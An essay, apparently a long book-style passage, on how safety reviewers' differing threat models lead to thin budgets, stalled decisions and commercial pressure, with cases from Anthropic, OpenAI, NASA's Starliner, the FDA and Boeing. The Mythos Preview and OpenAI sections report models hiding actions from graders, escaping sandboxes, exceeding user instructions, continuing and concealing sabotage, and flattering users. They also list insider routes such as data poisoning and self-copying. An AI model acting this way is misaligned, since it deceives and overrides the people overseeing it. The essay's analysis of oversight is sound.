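Suppose the company has 12 engineers to build a request filter, a monitoring system and stronger server security before the launch. Each control needs six engineers to be ready in time. A finished control cuts the chance of its threat by 80%. With only four engineers, a control will still be a prototype on launch day and will cut the chance by 10%. As before, each reviewer gives a 12% chance to the threat they fear most and 1% to each of the others.

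| Plan | Chance of at least one serious incident, according to two of the reviewers | According to the third |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Four engineers on each control | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Six engineers on each of two controls | 3.6% | 12.4% |

The third reviewer is the one whose most feared threat gets no control under the last plan. Under the equal split, each reviewer's estimate falls from 12% to 10.8% for their main threat and from 1% to 0.9% for each of the other two. Each reviewer then puts the chance of at least one threat occurring at 1 − (0.892 × 0.991 × 0.991), or 12.4%. The company has used all 12 engineers and barely reduced the danger in anyone's opinion.

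If the company finishes two controls instead, two reviewers think the agent has become much safer. The third thinks it is no less safe than under the equal split, because a prototype of their favourite control would have achieved so little. If the company drew lots for which control to leave out, each reviewer would expect an average risk of about 6.5%, which is lower than they would expect under the equal split. The equal split is still tempting because managers don't have to tell any reviewer that their main concern gets nothing.

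This depends on the controls having a minimum useful size. If four engineers could deliver two-thirds of the benefit of six, the equal split would also leave a risk of about 6.5%, and the company might as well choose it. If the first few engineers on each control delivered most of the benefit, the equal split would be the best plan. So before dividing the budget, the reviewers should ask how small each control can be and still work. They should also ask whether the launch can be delayed, because with 50% more time the same 12 engineers could finish all three controls, and every reviewer's estimate would fall to 2.8%.

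There is some evidence that companies spread themselves too thin. Gaba and Joseph report a study by Obloj and Sengul, who found that the more goals a company pursued, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them. This was true of goals for market share, costs and exports, but not of goals for revenue and profit margins. The study did not cover safety goals or test whether projects fell below a minimum size. But if the pattern holds more widely, adding safety goals would weaken a company's work on its other safety goals before it affected revenue.

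### Solving the problem or giving way

The kind of compromise a team reaches may depend on how its members argue. In a 2010 study of product development teams, Weingart, Todorova and Cronin distinguish problem solving from yielding. Colleagues who solve the problem together find out what each person needs and look for an option that provides it, while someone who yields gives up what they wanted so the work can continue. Both approaches may lead to a decision that is recorded in the minutes as unanimous.

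In the argument over human review of the agent's code, the misalignment reviewer wanted to check every change but yielded and accepted a random one in ten. If the agent makes one dangerous change, the company has a 10% chance of catching it. If the reviewer and the manager had talked for longer, the manager might have explained that customers object to delays, and the reviewer might have explained that the changes that worried them were those affecting permissions or logs, which make up 3% of the total. A human could then check all of those, which would delay fewer customers and catch far more dangerous changes, provided the reviewer is right about where the danger lies.

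An earlier 2008 working paper by the same three researchers gives some support to arguing things out. They surveyed 21 teams of design, engineering and business students. strategy+business' *Conflict May Enhance Team Performance* reports their finding that conflict can improve a team's performance and creativity, because differences between members can inspire better thinking while the team is generating ideas. For a safety team, this would be a reason to argue early, while people are still listing threats and possible controls.

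That is a lot to conclude from 21 student teams. Students who give in too easily may produce a dull product, but someone will probably tell them so. If safety reviewers give in too easily, they may not learn for years that a control is weak, because it looks the same as a strong one until someone attacks or the agent misbehaves. A safety team therefore has less chance to learn from its mistakes, and its members may find it harder to see the benefits of arguing.

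### Anthropic's research portfolio

An organisation may also spread its efforts because its members are uncertain, even if they agree with each other. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out a research plan for three possible situations. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make AI safe once it is far more capable than people, so the company's job is to prove this and warn others.

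Anthropic said it didn't know which situation it was in, and proposed a "portfolio approach" with work that would help in each. Researchers would study models' internal workings, use AI to help supervise AI, and train models on good methods as well as good results. They would also trace how training produces behaviour, study dangerous traits by creating them in small models, and measure AI's effects on society.

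Staff with very different threat models could have supported this plan, but the plan contains no evidence that they adopted it to settle an argument. Anthropic justified it by saying that AI behavior is hard to predict. The only internal disagreement Anthropic mentioned was about how far abilities would jump as computing power grew. A single person who was equally unsure might have chosen the same portfolio.

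Some of the research would be useful in more than one situation, much like a control that reduces several threats. Anthropic hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, might show whether a model that passed even very hard tests was safe or was deceiving its testers. Optimists and pessimists therefore both had reason to want this work.

By 2026 parts of the portfolio had become routine tests of new models. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that April included a study of the model's internal activity during destructive actions and cover-ups. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes one result. In one training episode, the model's internal activity showed it working out how to hide its actions from the grading software, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning.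 Anthropic has also trained deliberately misaligned models, as planned, but warned that results from those older models might not apply to Mythos Preview.

It is less clear whether Anthropic followed through on its plan to raise the alarm. In April 2026 it called it "alarming" that the world seemed on course for superhuman AI without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Anthropic had promised this kind of warning, but it also judged current risks to be low and had another model ready by June. The 2023 plan gave no budget or staff numbers for any line of research, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether each was big enough to succeed.

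### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. In tests the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a small number of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The decision was largely a response to the threat of hacking, but it also affected other threats.

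| Threat | What limited access achieved | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model for hacking | A large reduction, because few people had access | Misuse by a partner's staff, or by someone who obtained a partner's access |
| Outsiders use it to make chemical or biological weapons | A further precaution | Anthropic still relied on filters that block dangerous requests |
| The model misbehaves in outside systems | Fewer opportunities | Misbehaviour in the partners' systems |
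| The model misbehaves inside Anthropic | Nothing | Heavy use by staff for coding, research and security |
| Someone steals the weights | Little | Anthropic's own security still had to keep thieves out |

The most important omission is the risk from use inside the company. Staff had been using versions of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the announcement, lists six ways a misaligned model could do serious damage from inside the company. For example, it might deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of later models or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic said the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, so the company could not use limits on access to rule out any of the six. Anthropic relied instead on evidence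 that the model was unlikely to try, and on monitoring and security to stop the model if it did.

Before staff began using the model widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first, to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. A day was too short to test long tasks on networked systems. Early versions broke out of a restricted environment and posted details of the escape on public websites, published internal code against a user's wishes, and shut down more jobs than a user had asked them to. Nearly all the severe incidents involved these early versions, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved.

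Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that policymakers should see Mythos Preview mainly as a warning about loss of control rather than misuse. They cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model didn't begin sabotage unprompted. But when testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models and usually hid what it was doing.

They are right that keeping the public out did nothing to protect Anthropic from its own copy of the model, but policymakers don't have to choose between the two threats. Limiting access was a sensible response to hacking, and Anthropic assessed misalignment separately. Its protection inside the company was weaker. Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models, though it didn't think the errors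 were a significant danger at this level of ability. Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, examined how far people could trust the company's alignment assessment, but it also thought models of this level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

Anthropic's published reasons don't mention any disagreement among its staff about the release. Limited access was also a control that closely fitted one threat, as one would expect from a team that agreed about the main danger. But a divided team could have chosen it too, since people who feared misalignment would have had little reason to object.

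Anthropic has since used similar restrictions. In June it released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because of the model's powerful capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August the company also had a somewhat more capable model than Mythos 5, which it intended to use only internally. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but Anthropic's staff can still give it access to important systems. Anthropic's report also disclosed a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

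## When disagreement ends in delay

When people can't find a compromise, they may keep arguing. The effect of the delay depends on what happens by default. If nothing happens until the team agrees, delay holds the project back. If the work is already under way, it continues during the argument, and the people who want to continue can get their way without persuading anyone.

Suppose the three reviewers take nine weeks to decide about the AI agent. If the company hasn't released it and expects to earn $200,000 a week from it, the delay postpones $1.8 million of revenue but puts no customer at risk. If trial customers already have the agent, and each week brings a 1% chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident in nine weeks is about 8.6% (1 − 0.99⁹). The reviewers could have the same discussion in both cases, but the product manager would probably be impatient if the agent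 is unreleased and relaxed if customers already have it.

### How a decision gets stuck

Reviewers often delay a decision by asking for more evidence, which is hard to object to because each request can be reasonable. But a reviewer who thinks the agent can tell when it is being tested won't be reassured when it passes, and may ask for a different kind of test each time. Unless the reviewers say beforehand which results would change their minds, the requests can go on indefinitely.

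Giving every reviewer a veto makes the wait longer. Suppose each round of testing takes three weeks, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of being satisfied with the results, independently of the others. If everyone has to approve in the same round, a team of three has a 34% chance (0.7³) of finishing in a given round, so it needs 2.9 rounds on average, or about two months. A team of six needs 8.5 rounds, or about six months. The wait is much shorter if reviewers who have approved the agent don't have to approve it again.

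| Reviewers with a veto | Average wait if all must approve in the same round | Average wait if each approval stands |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 9 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Six | 25 weeks | 8 weeks |

Letting an approval stand is sometimes unwise. If the engineers rewrite the monitoring software to satisfy the misalignment reviewer, the theft reviewer may have good reason to check it again. The team could agree in advance on which changes require a second review.

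A decision can stall even when nobody is blocking it, because nobody takes responsibility for making it. Scott Snook and Jeffrey Connor (2005) call this structurally induced inaction in *The Price of Progress*, a study of disasters in organisations full of capable specialists. In one case, over northern Iraq in April 1994, two American fighter pilots shot down two American army helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. On the American radar plane controlling air traffic in the area, one controller was responsible for the helicopters and another for the fighters, and neither intervened. Dividing the work makes each specialist better at one part of it, but it also gives everyone a reason to think a problem is somebody else's responsibility.

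Two people who notice the same danger can each leave it to the other even if they agree about everything, but different threat models make this more likely. Say a misuse reviewer and a misalignment reviewer both notice a trial customer's agent probing a bank's website. The misuse reviewer assumes that the agent is malfunctioning and leaves the problem to the misalignment reviewer, who assumes that the customer told the agent to do it and leaves it to the misuse reviewer.

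### Bringing the Starliner crew home

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew. NASA expected the mission to last eight to 14 days. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it temporarily could not move forward. The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX Dragon capsule.

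Engineers found that a Teflon part in Starliner's thrusters swelled when hot and blocked the flow of propellant. They couldn't work out how much the thrusters could be used on the way home before this happened again, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said that when officials asked people whether they had enough data to decide, most wanted a little more.

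People also had different ideas of what the tests were for. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reports the views of Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's safety advisory panel. Boeing and the NASA office that managed its contract were signalling that the crew would probably return on Starliner, so many staff thought their task was to find a way to make that possible. Precourt thought NASA should have ruled Starliner out unless engineers learned how to stop the failures from recurring.

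Both approaches require the same tests and lead to the same decision if the results are clear. If the results are inconclusive, the decisions differ because the approaches put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Staff spent the summer testing without agreeing on which approach applied.

NASA could have settled part of this by formally declaring a mishap or close call soon after docking, which would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. The advisory panel found that without such a declaration, it was unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who had the authority to decide.

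The Space Review's *We failed them* describes what NASA's investigators learned from interviewing 66 people about the mission. The managers' meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend all of them in case one of them decided how the crew would return. That left technical teams too little time to analyse the data the meetings were about. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Others remembered yelling, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) adds that people berated safety engineers with their microphones muted.

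On 24 August, about eleven weeks after docking, NASA's leaders decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. Officials said at the time that the decision was unanimous and that the meetings had been tense but not heated. The later interviews make it hard to believe that the meetings stayed that way all summer. The decision may still have been unanimous, because people who have argued for weeks can agree once it's clear that more tests won't settle the matter.

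The Starliner astronauts were already on the station, so without a decision they would stay there. Precourt thought NASA was right to use the station as a safe haven while it ran tests. Waiting carried some risk because managers were relying on Starliner to bring the crew down if the station needed evacuating.

Before the launch, NASA had faced the same uncertainty about the thrusters, which had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, wrote in a letter that NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes at length that investigations of those flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a failure as unexplained. NASA accepted the risk and launched the crew in June, then kept them off Starliner in August over a similar unanswered question. By then NASA had seen the thrusters fail with people on board, which should have raised anyone's estimate of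 the danger. But the default had also changed, from launching on the scheduled date to staying on the station.

It is uncertain how much of the delay disagreement caused. A team in complete agreement would also have wanted to test the thrusters, and might have needed most of the summer. The arguments do seem to have made the work slower and much more unpleasant. Incentives mattered too. NASA admitted in February 2026 that it had let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. But that wish favoured bringing the crew home on Starliner, so it can't explain why NASA sent the capsule back without them. NASA also had a powerful incentive not to lose a third crew after Challenger and Columbia.

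Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September. On the way down, one of the crew module's 12 thrusters failed, leaving no backup for one direction of control. NASA's investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew. The astronauts came home on a Dragon the following March, nine months after launch. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that NASA won't put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028.

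The advisory panel became more critical over time. Tribou, in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, reports that the panel's first annual review after the flight commended NASA's handling of the mission. A year later the panel recommended that NASA require a timely declaration of any mishap or close call. Both judgements are defensible, because NASA made a sensible decision through a bad process. That process could easily have led to a worse decision if the crew had had nowhere safe to wait.

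### Disagreement in ordinary drug reviews

Drug reviews offer a more ordinary sample than Starliner, which people wrote about because something had gone wrong. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines the published files on all 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015, looking for cases where reviewers or their leaders disagreed about whether to approve a drug, which patients should take it or what conditions to attach.

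Forty-two of the files, or 24%, contained at least one disagreement. Twelve files contained a dispute about whether to approve the drug, ten about which patients it was for, and 35 about the terms of approval, such as safety warnings, follow-up studies or the wording of the label. Some files contained more than one kind. Of the 155 disagreements, 88% were between different disciplines or involved the agency's leaders, and the other 12% were between reviewers in the same discipline. This fits the idea that people with different training see different dangers, but each file contains reviews from many disciplines, so there are also more opportunities for disagreement between disciplines than within one.

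Of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute, 11 reached the market with a requirement for further study or a formal plan to manage the risks. These conditions look like compromises, although the researchers don't report how often undisputed drugs got them too. Someone in authority made a decision in every case, and the losing side's objections went into a public file.

The sample is also biased because it contains only approved drugs, which excludes disputes that ended in rejection or were still going on. This affects which side seems to win. Statisticians recommended against approval in three of the four approval disputes they took part in, while office directors, who are among the agency's leaders, did so in none of their five. A drug that an office director opposed would probably not have been in the sample. MacGregor and colleagues also didn't measure how long the reviews took. Their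 study is good evidence that people can disagree and still reach a decision, but not that disagreement causes no delay.

The agency also consults outside experts, who vote in public. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers their votes from 2010 to 2021. On first approvals, the agency's final decision differed from 25 of 207 votes (12%). In 20 of the 25, it eventually approved the drug after the advisers had voted against it, and in the other five, it never approved the drug they had supported. Some of the negative votes were advice to wait for the results of a trial, so they may have delayed a drug without stopping it.

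A new drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, so a stalled review protects patients if the drug is dangerous but deprives them of it if it is useful. A drug already on sale normally stays there until the agency acts, so a stalled review leaves patients taking it. Three times, the agency's advisers voted for a safety measure on a drug already in use, such as a new warning or changed dosage instructions, and the agency declined to adopt it. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the agency also acted to remove two approved uses of a cancer drug, asking for their withdrawal after its advisers had voted to keep them.

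### The user OpenAI decided not to report

In 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days, and passed the posts to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell them. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school.

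Accounts differ on who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, while Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, describes the group of staff as debating the question and deciding against a report. Who decided affects what role the disagreement played. If most of the dozen wanted to call the police and managers overruled them, the problem was authority. If the group was evenly split, there may have been no report because not reporting was the default. The published accounts are consistent with both possibilities.

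The company said it didn't report the user to the police because the posts didn't show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". That rule put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to report the user, and the word "imminent" made it especially hard to meet. A person may be dangerous for months before an attack is imminent, and the company had just banned the account through which it might have seen the danger grow. Unless someone is assigned to review such a case again, a decision to wait before calling the police becomes permanent.

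The ban also suggests a threat model, although this is an inference. Closing the account removes the danger that someone will use ChatGPT to plan an attack, but it does almost nothing about the danger that a teenager will shoot people. Anyone who asked only whether OpenAI had taken the posts seriously could not have told these two views apart.

An employee could oppose reporting a user to the police without being indifferent to the danger. Many people write about violence and never hurt anyone. Even if the reviewers could narrow the flagged users down to a group in which 1 in 100 would go on to attack somebody, which would be impressively accurate, reporting the whole group would send the police to 99 harmless people for each attacker. The employee might also worry about privacy, or about what an armed police visit might do to a troubled teenager.

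Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, described the apology as necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already called for a national threshold for such reports, which would at least stop the standard of proof from depending on who is in the meeting.

OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. Its published rule is to notify the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The earlier posts had not met a very similar threshold. The company's internal guidance may have changed more than the published rule suggests, but someone applying that rule as written could make the same decision again.

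The lawsuits in OPB's headline, filed in September, offer an explanation based on incentives. They allege that executives cared more about the company's image than about safety. The dozen employees' messages to each other at the time would be much better evidence, and the lawsuits may make them public.

### Pauses with an owner and an end

A deliberate pause looks like paralysis from outside, but it has a condition for ending and a person with the authority to start and end it. Staff can test whether they are in a deliberate pause by asking who could restart the work and what would persuade that person. For much of the summer of 2024, people working on Starliner would have given different answers to those questions.

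In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules, which the company was also rewriting. It then announced a partial pause on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* gives the details. Some of the affected work used reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results.

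| Work | What OpenAI did | Reported condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Paused it for two weeks | The two weeks end |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Kept it on hold | None |
| Much of the research on Astra and hacking | Paused it | The work meets a tougher security standard |

The research on Astra and hacking comes closest to a deliberate pause with a proper condition for ending it, although outsiders can't check the standard. The two-week pause had an end but no test to pass. The hold on the largest run may have had a condition that OpenAI didn't publish. If it had none, ending the hold would have depended on somebody deciding that enough time had passed.

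It is unclear whether argument or a visible incident brought about the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Altman explaining that the company had always promised to act if models' abilities outstripped progress on safety. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face a month earlier. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites an unnamed source who said that the break-in had started a broader shift in thinking at AI companies.

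The timing suggests that the break-in influenced OpenAI more than employees' warnings did. Employees had warned about security beforehand, but the hacking tests had continued. Within weeks of the break-in, OpenAI had stopped several kinds of work. However, the finding about Astra came at about the same time and might have been enough by itself. Staff may also have had some influence by leaving. The company had lost its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause.

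An incident doesn't determine the response, either. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests that summer, and a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environment, whereas Anthropic had connected its models to the internet by mistake. Both companies had evidence of a configuration error and of a model willing to attack strangers. People who focus on the error will want to fix the configuration, while people who focus on the model's behavior may want to stop training it.

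OpenAI's next pause had a clearer cause. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In June, on-call staff had let a hacking test continue after an alert. This time the company stopped far more work over what seems to have been a smaller event. By November it was training its most advanced models without live internet access, so the pause had at least led to a specific fix. Staff may have argued about how long the pause should last, but the decision to pause was already settled because everyone could see the incident.

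A pause is easier to end when it depends on specific repairs. An engineer can check whether a training system is connected to the internet, and reviewers with very different threat models will accept the answer. It's much harder for them to agree that a model is aligned. Freedman told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally. If a company's reviewers can't agree on what would count as verification, a pause that depends on it has no natural end, and the people losing money from the pause will eventually propose ending it.

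## When disagreement lets commercial pressure decide

People who lose money from a delay can usually say how much. At the company with the AI agent, the sales staff expect to earn $200,000 a week, and a rival will take those customers if the launch slips, so a four-week delay would cost $800,000. Nobody at the launch meeting disputes this forecast, though the three reviewers constantly dispute each other's figures.

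Suppose a serious incident would cost the company $20 million, and four weeks' work on any one threat would cut its chance by 80%. As before, each reviewer puts the chance of the threat they fear most at 12% and of each of the others at 1%. The misuse reviewer thinks four weeks on the request filter would cut the chance of misuse from 12% to 2.4%, which is worth $1.92 million on average (9.6% of $20 million). The other two think it would cut the chance from 1% to 0.2%, which is worth $160,000. The product manager averages the three values, gets about $750,000 and decides that the filter isn't worth the wait. The calculations for monitoring and server security give the same result, so the agent ships on time with none of the three.

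If all three reviewers had put misuse at 12%, each would have valued the filter at $1.92 million and the manager would have waited, even if none of them had been more worried overall.

The manager hasn't ignored anyone. When people can't tell which danger is the real one, each control is less likely to be the one that matters, so waiting for it is less worthwhile. But the $20 million covers only the company's own losses. If an incident also did $20 million of damage to the public, counting that damage would raise the value of each control to about $1.5 million, enough to justify the delay despite the disagreement.

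A less scrupulous manager who has already decided to launch can use the disagreement as an excuse. Suppose each reviewer, asked about a particular danger, has an 80% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one won't object is 49% with three reviewers (1 − 0.8³) and 74% with six. The manager can then quote that reviewer at the launch meeting.

Some experimental evidence suggests that mixed messages are less persuasive. In 1969 the psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues asked groups of six to name the colour of slides, all of which were blue. Two members of each group were actors. When the actors called every slide green, the other four said green 8.4% of the time, compared with 1.25% when the actors called only two-thirds of the slides green. The effect was small even at its strongest, and the actors contradicted themselves rather than each other,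 so the experiment is only a rough guide to how disagreement between colleagues affects a launch meeting.

### Drift towards the limit

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how an organisation can become more dangerous without anyone choosing to make it so. He described everyday work as having three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation goes out of business; beyond the second, people have more work than they can cope with; and beyond the third, they have accidents.

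Managers push work away from the first limit by asking for it to be cheaper and faster, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do it. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third limit. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs and keep the ones that save money or effort. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules, with the two pressures giving them an overall direction.

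The limit of safe operation is much harder to see than approaching bankruptcy, which shows in the accounts, or tiredness, which people can feel. It is especially hard to see where an organisation has several layers of protection, because nothing happens when one layer is removed and the others still work. Each department can use up some of the safety margin without knowing that others have done the same. Rasmussen's examples included the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people who designed the ship, planned its timetable and managed its loading made their decisions separately, and few could have seen how those decisions would combine.

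Rasmussen's model doesn't require disagreement, so a team with one shared threat model could drift just as far. Disagreement could plausibly speed up the drift, because if nobody agrees where the limit is, it's hard to refute someone who says it is still far off. But Rasmussen's model doesn't include this effect, and the accidents he discusses don't test it.

Drift is also a little too easy to find afterwards, because people can attribute any accident to it and say that an organisation without one hasn't drifted far enough yet. Studies of many companies are a better test. The economist Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). Lower profits were associated with higher accident rates, mainly among the smaller airlines, much as Rasmussen would have expected.

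Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve's *Safe or Profitable?* (2019) complicates that picture because it found that financially weak airlines responded more strongly to poor safety records. Gaba and Greve compared each airline's safety and profits with benchmarks, then looked at how the airlines changed their fleets. Replacing aircraft can improve safety, but it costs money, so the two goals can conflict. If drift were the only influence, airlines short of money should have been the slowest to respond.

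Both studies could be right. A poor airline might have more accidents because it has little money for prevention, and then react more strongly to each one because it couldn't survive another. Reacting to an accident is also easier than preventing the first one. An airline's staff have no reason to disagree about whether a plane has crashed, and passengers can choose another airline. An AI company trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has no past case to react to, and its customers may never hear about its near misses. Commercial pressure can therefore favour safety, but probably only when failures are visible and hurt the company's business.

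### The training Boeing wanted to avoid

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

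The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the aircraft in September 2020. People at Boeing had noticed several dangers.

| Who | What worried them | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot in a simulator, 2012 | Took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic" | Kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds |
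| An engineer, 2015 | Asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS | Kept the single sensor |
| An engineer working on cockpit systems | Wanted another way to check airspeed, which might have detected bad sensor readings | Turned it down, by the engineer's account because of its cost and possible effect on training |
| A senior manager at the factory, 2018 | Feared that tired workers on a tight schedule would make mistakes | Continued production |

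The first two concerns were far more serious together than apart. Relying on a single sensor might be tolerable if pilots always responded to a mistaken MCAS activation within four seconds, and slower responses might be acceptable if those activations almost never happened. The factory manager had a separate concern, and the committee didn't establish that factory conditions caused either crash.

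Boeing's much simpler commercial aim was to let pilots of the older 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Everyone could judge a proposed change against this aim without understanding the engineering. Minutes from 2013 record staff worrying that the FAA might demand more certification work and training if they described MCAS as a new function. They planned to present it outside the company as part of an existing system. In 2016, the year Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, it asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

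So Boeing fits the mechanism fairly well, with scattered warnings on one side and a single shared target on the other. It fits an explanation based on incentives at least as well. A sincere defence is available, because Boeing expected pilots to treat a misfiring MCAS as a familiar fault for which they had already memorised a procedure. Someone who believed that could honestly think simulator sessions were a waste of money. The test pilot's ten seconds should have shaken that belief, but the committee found that Boeing staff who knew of the result didn't pass it to the FAA. A 2016 survey by Boeing of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf found that 39% perceived undue pressure. (The committee's majority staff wrote the report knowing how the story ended, which makes every one of these warnings look more conspicuous than it was.)

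Disagreement is harder to blame for what happened between the two crashes. After the first, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Even with this official estimate, the default was to keep flying, and the FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Officials may have reasoned that another crash in the meantime was unlikely because the fleet was still small and the fix would take only months, but the second crash came less than five months after the first.

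### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and has since described the mistake in unusual detail.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed review. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thinks weakened the signals that had kept flattery under control. Before the launch, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to weigh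 against the good results. The company considered holding the update back because of their concerns, but launched it because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Adding more users wouldn't have fixed the flaw in the user trial. People tend to enjoy flattery, so dangerous flattery looked like a success in the results. The expert testers could notice the problem because they considered more than whether they liked the answers.

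This is good evidence that a measured benefit can outweigh an unmeasured danger, but weaker evidence about commercial pressure. Users' approval is commercially valuable, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone arguing about revenue or a deadline, and a charity with the same test results might have made the same choice. OpenAI also hasn't said how often expert testers think a model feels off before a launch that goes well. If they often do, ignoring them this time was more reasonable than it looks. OpenAI said it would in future let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' impressions, which at least gives testers a reason to report those impressions.

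### Accounts of haste at OpenAI

Other complaints about OpenAI concern time. Fortune (2024) reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of the original GPT-4o. It also said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and a more eager commercial team. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about core priorities for "quite some time", according to Fortune (2024) that month. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI's leaders replied that they didn't know when they would reach their safety standard for releases and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

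In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation argued that OpenAI had abandoned its founding commitment to put safety first. It drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, according to Tech Brew. Amodei had also worked at OpenAI, but he now runs its main competitor, Anthropic. Altman told the magazine that so many safety researchers had left because "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

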